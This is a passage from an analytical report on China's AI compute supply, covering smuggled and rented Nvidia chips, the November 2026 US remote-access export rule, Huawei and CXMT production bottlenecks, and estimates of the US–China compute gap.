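Smuggled chips have always cost more than the original price, but the premium has varied a lot. The figures below come from Epoch AI's case list, except for the last two rows, which are mainland asking prices that CNA reported in October 2026. Most of the figures include part of the server's price as well as the chip's.

| Period | Sale | Price per chip | Multiple of the original or licensed price |
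|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | About 2,000 chips | about $51,000 | 2.1 |
| 2024–25 | 4,800 chips | about $48,000 | 1.3 |
| 2024–25 | 2,400 chips | $50,000 | – |
| April–July 2025 | More than $1 billion of chips, over half of them B200s | about $42,000 | – |
| October 2025 | Server with eight H200s | about $36,000 | 1.3 |
| October 2026 | Server with eight H200s | about $112,000 | 4 |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, and their total computing power tripled, while buyers were still paying 1.3 to 2.1 times the original price. Sellers could evidently find many more chips without charging much more for each. Southeast Asia was importing many Nvidia chips, and few people were checking where they ended up.

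The 2026 price jump is harder to interpret. If the supply of smuggled chips rose by 1% for every 1% rise in price, a tripled price would have tripled the supply. If it rose by only 0.25%, supply would have grown by about 32%. Nobody has published a volume estimate for 2026, so neither can be ruled out. But China's spending on AI infrastructure roughly doubled in 2026. If spending on smuggled chips also doubled while the price tripled, buyers got a third fewer chips. Smuggling would then have become riskier or harder, which fits the Supermicro arrests and the scrutiny of Megaspeed. Some of the price increase is unrelated to smuggling, since server prices rose for legal buyers too.

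If Chinese buyers' budgets fell, smuggling would probably fall by much less than spending. Under the two responses just described, buyers who spend 10% less get about 5% or 2% fewer chips. Relative to the 2025 median of 480,000 H100e, that is 24,000 or 10,000 fewer H100e a year. Prices could also fall a long way before smuggling became unprofitable. In 2025, sellers moved hundreds of thousands of chips at less than half of today's premium, so halving the price would return them to about that position, unless the risk of prosecution has since raised what they need to earn.

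The size of the effect also depends on which buyers lose money. Dealers told reporters in 2024 that typical orders were 200 or 300 chips, which suits start-ups and mid-sized companies more than ByteDance. These smaller companies depend on investors, whose enthusiasm for Chinese AI fell sharply in the second half of 2026. But a state-owned telecoms company such as China Telecom can keep buying in a recession, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions restricted Nvidia chips in a data centre that China Telecom used.

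Policy has affected demand for smuggled chips at least as much as money has. The American block on the H20 in April 2025 sent buyers to smugglers, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to weaken when the United States lifted the block in July. If Beijing released the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, smugglers would lose customers even if China's economy were doing well.

### Renting chips in other countries

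Chinese companies rent advanced chips because the rules bar them from buying them, even abroad. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement covers their foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Renting the same chips seemed to be legal. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026). INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

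ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies have access to about 1 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up the clusters they are known to use, the largest of which is ByteDance's with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor. It then adds a range for rentals from American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk regards this as the least certain part of its count. The median is more than double its figure for smuggled chips.

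*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives much wider bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and removes chips sold to China, to companies that don't rent them out and to the leading American AI laboratories. That leaves about 9 million rentable H100e, and Chinese customers would have had to outbid everyone else to use them all. The lower bound adds up reported deals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. The best available estimate is between 670,000 and 1 million H100e, but ChinaTalk also relies on reported deals, so a large unreported deal could raise it.

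Chinese companies seem able to train large models on these chips from far away, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. In training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and an engineer in Shenzhen can start the job and collect the result remotely. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

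### Paying rent in dollars

A company that buys chips pays most of the cost upfront, while one that rents them spreads the cost over the contract. Rental payments usually count as operating expenses, although accounting rules put some long leases on the balance sheet. ByteDance's and Tencent's capital spending can therefore understate what they pay for compute.

Tencent's Japanese deal covers 15,000 B200s, equal to about 34,000 H100e. If the contract lasts five years, at the short end of what Tan reports for reservations in Southeast Asia, Tencent pays $240 million a year, or about $7,000 per H100e. At that rate, renting the 1 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate would cost around $7 billion a year. Buying as many H200s at $27,000 each would cost about $28 billion upfront, not counting buildings and power.

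Renting therefore helps a start-up that has income or investors but can't raise a large sum. It also makes access to computing power more vulnerable to a downturn, because a company can keep using chips it bought in a good year but loses rented ones when it stops paying. Long contracts let customers who can keep paying hold on to the chips for longer, but they also commit a struggling company to payments it can't reduce.

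Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad normally pay in dollars or another foreign currency. If the yuan lost 10% of its value against the dollar, rent in dollars would cost 11% more in yuan. Tencent's $240 million annual rent would rise from about 1.6 billion to 1.8 billion yuan. That increase is small for a company that earned 65 billion yuan in net profit in one quarter, but it would matter to a loss-making start-up whose customers pay in yuan. So far, the yuan's rise in 2026 has helped renters.

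Income earned abroad removes most of this risk. ByteDance can pay a Malaysian data centre from TikTok's earnings without converting any yuan, and MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad. A slump in Chinese consumer spending would barely reduce the money these companies use to rent computing power.

China's capital controls restrict renting computing power abroad less than building data centres there. Since 1996, companies have been able to exchange yuan to pay for imports of goods and services if their bank accepts the paperwork. Renting computing power counts as importing a service, while building a data centre in Johor is an investment abroad and needs registration or approval. When money was leaving China quickly in 2015 and 2016, the authorities tightened checks on foreign payments, especially for outward investment. They could do so again in a severe crisis. But $7 billion a year in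 rent is less than 1% of China's trade surplus, so the country has no shortage of dollars that would justify cutting off renters.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, when the government published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Early press reports had it taking effect at once. The full text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls rentals through the sale and use of the chips:

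- Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that it gives Chinese companies, taken together, more than 12 million units of total processing performance.
- Operators that already provide more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient's parent company is American and the seller reports the shipment.
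- Chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees, do not count.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the threshold equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network when applying it. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times. Chinese companies would need space in more than 1,300 unconnected data centres to host ChinaTalk's million H100e while keeping each site below the threshold.

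Sellers must also identify their customers' customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. If a data centre won't or can't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty also falls on data centre operators, including American companies running sites abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for preapproved companies. That affects Chinese developers who, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, had been negotiating to rent Nvidia's Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

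The rule has three weaknesses. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could license much of this business, as it has licensed H200s. The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they aren't exported. Before the rule, Tan warned that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centres instead, though Tan thinks they have avoided these because US intelligence agencies can more easily watch them there. Finally, the rule's legal basis is open to challenge, because BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed that bill in January, but it has not become law.

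BIS also argues that part of the business was never legal, because a data centre has needed a licence since 2023 if more than 50% of its computing power went to a Chinese customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had told data centre operators earlier in November that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China.

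Before any deadline, Nvidia reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia's government said it would comply with the American rules and asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. Malaysian data centres will also have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

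### What money can still buy

Before the rule, changes in Chinese spending affected the amount of compute from rental more than from any other route. Chinese customers used perhaps 1 million of the 9 million H100e available to rent worldwide, so a 10% increase in their demand would have been about 1% of the market and barely raised the price. If a 1% higher price brought out 4% more capacity, Chinese renters who cut their spending by 10% would have lost about 8% of their compute, or 83,000 H100e, once their contracts came up for renewal. That is several times the loss from the same cut in spending on smuggled chips.

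Under the rule, supply now limits most of this. The number of chips above the threshold that a Chinese company can rent abroad depends on licences, as it does for the H200. If every operator complied and BIS approved nothing, Chinese companies would lose nearly all the compute they rent outside the United States, except what the recommender exemption covers, whether the economy was in a boom or a recession.

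Chips already installed may stay in use longer than that. An operator that ignores the deadline risks its future supply of Nvidia chips, but the one already serving a Chinese customer on a seven-year contract might accept that risk for a high enough rent. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't make clear which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift, which gives such operators a possible legal argument. Chinese customers could therefore keep renting some installed chips, but they would find it much harder to add new ones.

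The $7 billion that companies save on rent would buy only about 64,000 smuggled H200s a year at October's asking price, and fewer once the extra demand raised the price. The licence requirement for Southeast Asia also makes it harder for smugglers to find chips just as they gain customers, so the premium will probably rise. There are no reliable reports yet of prices since the rule.

Tencent and Alibaba reported their results in the week of the rule, and both discussed training new models separately from running existing ones. Tencent's Martin Lau warned that its next Hunyuan model would take longer to train and said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). James Mitchell, also of Tencent, expected its cloud business to get by on a small number of Chinese chips. Executives have reason to play down bad news when speaking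 to investors, so Lau's admission is more telling than Mitchell's forecast. It is also good evidence that Tencent was using rented chips for training, which ChinaTalk had doubted.

Alibaba's Eddie Wu was less specific. He said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the company's Qwen models, but warned that cloud revenue growth, 53% in the third quarter, could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. He also said that chips designed by Alibaba's T-Head unit could already train very large models. If so, Alibaba's difficulty is getting enough of them, since Wu does not expect T-Head's output to ramp up until 2027 or 2028. Lau similarly predicted that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips and that the controls would speed up the development of those chips.

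## Making AI chips in China

Tencent and Alibaba now expect to rely on Chinese chips, which need no American licence and which Beijing encourages companies to make. Turning money into usable compute still takes five steps, and the step with the least capacity limits the total. The waiting times in the table are rough estimates from the projects described below it.

| Step | What more money buys | How soon | What it can't buy at present |
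|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers, test chips | One to two years | Denser transistors |
| Logic wafers | Older lithography machines, new production lines, losses on low yields | One to three years | EUV machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Wafers moved out of ordinary memory, new factories, losses on low yields | Six months to three years | Legal supplies from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Packaging | Bonding machines, most of them uncontrolled | About a year | Reliable stacking of large logic dies |
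| Software | Engineers posted to customers | Gradually, over years | A user base like Nvidia's |

### Design

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips, according to Epoch AI. It designs the chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the logic dies. Huawei's main AI chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and suits processing users' prompts. The 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast, which helps with training and generating answers. Both have about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so each counts as 0.5 H100e.

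Huawei designed the 950 around the weaknesses of Chinese factories. The yield, or share of chips that work, falls steeply as a die gets larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies from the same production line would. The same formula, 0.7 raised to the power of the area divided by 137, gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies of the 950. By this estimate, the smaller die roughly doubled the yield, but it also made the chip slower.

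China already has plenty of AI chip designs. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) covers about ten Chinese designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba. DeepSeek is helping to design Huawei's future Ascend chips, according to Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor*. More money for design would pay for engineers and test chips, but all these companies need wafers and memory from the same few factories, so another well-funded designer would mostly divide the same supply differently.

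Huawei can also announce chips faster than it can make them. In September it said its next training chip, the 960DT, would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports. The 960DT is nine months ahead of schedule and will have 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Inc. Russia. Huawei's roadmap doubles arithmetic speed with each generation, so a 960DT would do about 7 trillion operations a second per gigabyte of memory, compared with more than 10 trillion for the smallest 950DT, which has 96 gigabytes. While memory is scarce, switching to the newer chip would therefore cut the computing power Huawei gets from its memory by about a third. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply can't keep up.

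### Logic wafers

SMIC prints the Ascend 950 with its N+3 process, which fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits 224 million. According to JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer (a silicon disc on which many dies are printed at once) into finished Ascend processors, while TSMC needs around three at similar nodes.

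China can increase its wafer output by buying more equipment. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025 China could still import ASML's NXT:1980, an older lithography machine that can print 7-nanometre-class chips. Chinese factories also stockpile machines before new controls begin, since Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American rules months late or not at all. Huawei alone has bought more than $9 billion of equipment for its own factories. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC reportedly aims higher, for 100,000 a month after a two-year expansion and half a million by 2030.

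AI chips need only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity. A wafer holds about 143 dies for Huawei's 950 series, and if 35% of them work, that is enough for 25 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million of these chips in 2026. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, making that many would take about 4,400 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues likewise found that a single-digit percentage of capacity would be enough for more than a million dies. Spending more on logic wafers would therefore add few AI chips in 2026 or 2027.

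This surplus may not last. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until the middle or end of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). TrendForce also lists advanced logic, memory and packaging as in short supply in China. But most of SMIC's wafers go into older chip types, so a company-wide shortage is weak evidence about the lines that make Ascend dies.

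China currently cannot buy EUV machines, but Chinese start-ups are trying to build the parts. In October, Langdao Silex showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's sources produce several hundred watts. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product within three to five years, but the experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports that EUVIC Optics, which has its own prototype, raised about $7 million in November, mainly from a Singapore fund.

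Heavy spending might bring Chinese EUV machines sooner, but is unlikely to bring them before 2030. ASML delivered its first EUV test machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology only in 2019. China is closer to replacing the older immersion lithography machines, which shine their light through water. It has begun making its own for limited use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had announced a machine of this older kind years ago, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

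### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the biggest limit on China's output of AI chips. Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and joining them with thousands of fine vertical connections. Beijing evidently regards HBM as the weak point. In the 2025 trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues.

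Epoch AI's September 2026 model estimates Huawei's production from how much memory the company can get. The median estimate is 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows the number of chips in each group multiplied by their speed relative to the H100.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory other than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
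| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. More than 40% of Huawei's computing power depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that will run out this year. Huawei's chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory provide, in total, about a two-hundredth as much computing power as Nvidia's.

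Some of these inputs are weak. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, and calls the estimate highly speculative. It thinks the 950PR uses the kind of memory found in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a Huawei card built on the 950PR has 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei doesn't say who makes that memory.

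Huawei's revenue forecast also seems too low for the total. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is only $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips. The much older 910B sold for about $16,000 (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*), and at that price $12 billion would pay for 750,000 chips. Either later orders and price rises have greatly raised Huawei's revenue, or it is making fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports the higher figure.

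ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and its main hope for HBM. The company has plenty of money. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice what the Big Fund is likely to invest in a year. It had lost 5 billion yuan in the same period a year earlier.

Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, meets specifications, compared with around 70% of SK Hynix's, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If a wafer costs both companies the same, each usable stack costs CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as it costs SK Hynix. CXMT still plans to begin limited production by the end of the year.

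Money can cover that extra cost, and buyers are already paying part of it. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers have raised prices by 20% to 50%, and Inc. Russia reports a price of more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for the 950DT. Money does less to raise the yield, because engineers find the causes of defects by running many wafers and correcting the process. Experienced engineers speed this up, and CXMT has hired some from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

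The state could also pay CXMT to use more of its wafers for HBM instead of ordinary memory. The company's three factories process about 300,000 wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works, expects 30,000 of them to go to HBM by the end of 2026. CXMT's sales of 269 billion yuan in nine months come to about 100,000 yuan a wafer, so moving another 30,000 wafers a month into HBM would cost it around 36 billion yuan a year in ordinary sales, minus whatever the HBM sold for. The state could afford this, as it is about half of the Big Fund's yearly investment. CXMT would also need more machines to connect and stack the dies. The controls cover some of these, but Patel and colleagues think that older machines running more slowly would do.

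### Packaging and software

Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory on a shared base. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this work for foreign chipmakers for decades, and the export controls don't cover most bonding machines. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. CXMT is spending at least 17.1 billion yuan on a Shanghai plant, due by the end of 2026, to stack and package HBM. Investment probably adds capacity faster in packaging than in any other stage of making AI chips, but the plants still need working memory dies to package.

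Huawei's long-term plan also relies on packaging. Its LogicFolding method stacks one logic layer on another to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. Huawei started with a phone chip in 2026, plans to use the method in AI chips from 2030, and aims to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. A stack works only if both layers do. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of the stacks will, but if 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, only about 1% of the stacks will.

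For now, Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend chips and draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Larger systems coming to market will link up to 8,192 chips, but chips that are far apart will share connections that can become congested. Companies with cheap electricity can afford the extra power, but Ascend chips are scarce and each large system uses many of them.

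Better software can raise output without new chips. SemiAnalysis found that one program for running models generated almost five times as much text per second as another on identical Nvidia hardware. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

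CANN has improved since then. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it. Huawei can hire engineers to fix faults in its tools, but it needs customers to find them first. The shortage of Nvidia chips helps by pushing skilled engineers to use the tools and report problems.

### What Epoch AI expects by 2030

For later years, Epoch AI first calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will start 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. XMC, a smaller maker in Wuhan, adds a tenth as much. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers take more. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are already testing CXMT's HBM3E for products due from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly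 begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. T-Head can't expand much before that memory arrives, which fits with Alibaba expecting T-Head's output to rise in 2027 or 2028.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM alone | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
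| 2030, optimistic expansion of Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

The smuggling case would cost more than $40 billion, over three times what China probably paid for smuggled finished chips in 2025, and Epoch AI itself calls it implausible. The 2030 case assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month. With that capacity, Huawei would produce about 8 to 13 million H100e.

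In this model, China's memory supply gains on Nvidia's, but Huawei's chips fall further behind. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic for each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia almost 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so it still has about 100 times as much computing power. Each extra gigabyte of Chinese memory will therefore close less of the gap than it would today. These figures overstate Nvidia's lead a little for running AI models, where memory speed matters more. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output is 3.2% of Nvidia's.

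### What doubling investment would change

Suppose China doubled its spending on new HBM capacity from January 2027, so that CXMT added 50,000 wafers a month of capacity over the year instead of the planned 25,000. Epoch AI assumes a memory wafer takes five months to reach a finished chip, so only wafers started by the end of July could go into chips finished in 2027. Under current plans, CXMT will start about 385,000 HBM wafers for that year's chips if capacity grows steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures. If the extra machines came into use at an even pace from 1 January, they would add about 51,000 wafers, or 13%. If ordering, installing and testing them took six months, the gain in 2027 would be close to zero.

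Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2028 gives roughly 470,000 H100e from Chinese HBM in 2027, so doubled investment would add at most about 60,000. If Huawei also made as many chips with slower memory as in 2026, its total would be about 850,000 H100e, not counting any made with smuggled memory. That is no more than in 2026, because the growth in Chinese HBM only replaces the foreign stockpile.

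Building a new factory takes longer than installing new machines in an existing one. XMC has been building a small HBM line since February 2024, and nobody has confirmed any output from it. A DRAM factory usually needs about two years before it produces much, so one approved in January 2027 would add little to supply before 2029.

By 2030 these delays would matter much less. Epoch AI's optimistic case adds 17 times the 2026 HBM capacity by then. Doubling that addition would raise Huawei's output from 12–18 million H100 equivalents to 23–35 million, or up to about a third of what Nvidia will make in 2028. That range is an upper limit because the extra memory would also need extra logic dies. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser than N+3, so at this year's yields the optimistic case alone would need 80,000 to 120,000 advanced wafers a month, and the doubled version about twice that.

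SMIC could meet that demand if it reached its goal of half a million wafers a month, but not if it stayed near the 80,000 forecast for 2027. How much of the extra money went into making more chips would then depend on the supply of older lithography machines. If half of it went to higher equipment prices and scrapped wafers, Huawei's output in 2030 would be about 18 to 26 million H100e.

### Which link a recession would damage

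SMIC depends more on Chinese consumers than the other chipmakers do. It made 90.8% of its sales in China in the third quarter of 2026, and 55% of its wafer revenue came from consumer electronics and smartphones. Many of its costs stay the same when demand falls, because depreciation and amortisation, mostly of its factories and machines, make up about 42% of the cost of sales, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). If its revenue and its other costs both fell by 10%, its quarterly gross profit would drop by 20%, from $953 million to $763 million.

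SMIC already has less cash to spare than it did in the spring. Its operating cash flow halved from the second quarter to the third, and its net debt rose. It cut capital spending from $1.83 billion to $1.09 billion over the same period, according to 世界新聞網's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*, although 97.3% of its capacity was in use. In a slump, SMIC would probably postpone production lines for older chips first, since the government cares most about advanced ones.

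A recession could free some capacity for AI chips. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors and Ascend AI dies on the same advanced lines, so weaker phone sales would release wafers, though this would help little while memory supply limits AI chip production. If ordinary memory earned less, CXMT would also give up less income by making HBM instead. But Huawei is learning to stack logic layers by making tens of millions of phone chips, so lower phone sales would give it less practice before it uses the method in AI chips in 2030.

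CXMT's profits depend on the worldwide price of memory, which the AI boom has pushed up. The company was losing money a year ago, and the end of the boom would hurt it much more than another year of weak retail sales in China. New makers of lithography parts are the most vulnerable if investors become nervous. Damage to them would go unnoticed for years, because machines that use their parts are unlikely to print AI chips before the 2030s.

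### Will the gap with Nvidia close?

McGuire reached nearly the same conclusion as Epoch AI a year earlier, by assuming numbers of chips rather than counting memory. The 2% estimate for 2027 already assumes 4 million Ascend chips, and even a hundredfold increase in production would leave Huawei at less than half of Nvidia's output. Both analyses rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps, so both would need revising if either company departed from its roadmap.

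Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued the opposite. In 2025 he said that China was "right behind us", and in 2026 that US export policy had "already largely backfired", because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Licensed sales have since resumed, but according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. These claims are compatible with Epoch AI's numbers, since Huawei can lead the Chinese market even if China gets few chips overall. Xu also said that Huawei has no plans for large exports because it can't meet demand at home.

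Past progress gives Huang some support. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. However, the Chinese chip in the 2025 comparison was the 910C, and a teardown found that it contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 950, which depends much more on SMIC, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times by 2027.

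If Huawei met its roadmap and Nvidia kept to its past pace, Huawei would roughly stop falling further behind. Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' speed between the 950PR in early 2026 and the Ascend 970 in late 2028, doubling it about every 1.4 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled every 1.43 years. It also calculates that recent changes to US export rules shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That nearly sevenfold reduction is larger than the fourfold gain Huawei plans by the end of 2028.

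Huawei could catch up with Nvidia soonest in memory speed. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei's Ascend 980, due in 2029, should read its memory almost 75% faster than Nvidia's Rubin, though it would have less than half the computing power. However, Rubin is a 2026 chip, and Huawei needs Chinese suppliers to produce advanced high-bandwidth memory in volume, which none has done.

A better argument against the pessimists is that Huawei has already worked around a memory limit in one forecast. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that CXMT's HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and that Huawei could not reach a million without more foreign memory. They were about right on CXMT, but they thought slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model that least needs fast memory, and the chip makes up half of Epoch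 AI's estimate for 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 1% for 2028 also leaves out chips with slower memory, but adding as many 950PRs as in 2026 would raise it to only about 1.4%.

Tencent's Martin Lau expects the controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking, and industry observers in Ma's article call the switch to domestic chips irreversible. They are mainly talking about replacing imports. China could replace imported chips for running models within a few years, especially if CXMT's yields improve, and still make far less computing power than Nvidia. It would not match Nvidia's output by 2030 under any of these forecasts. Nvidia also plans to stack logic layers in 2028 using TSMC's much denser process, two years before Huawei's first stacked AI chip.

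## How large the compute gap is and how much of it is money

Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, but Chinese companies also use chips that they import, smuggle or rent. The compute gap, the ratio of American AI developers' available compute to that of Chinese developers, is therefore smaller than the gap in production. Its size depends on whether one counts all the chips in place or only this year's, and whether one compares countries or individual developers.

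| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside the country, sold since 2022 | 72% of world compute | about 10% | 7 |
| Chips owned by its companies, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Chips its companies can use anywhere, end of 2025 | about 14 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e | 5 |
| Chips added in 2026 | about 24 million H100e | 1.8 million bought, 2.5 million with rentals | 13 or 9 |
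| Chips of one leading developer | OpenAI: 1.7 million H100e (end of 2025) | DeepSeek: 80,000 H100e (planned, about 2028) | 21 |

### Why estimates of the total disagree

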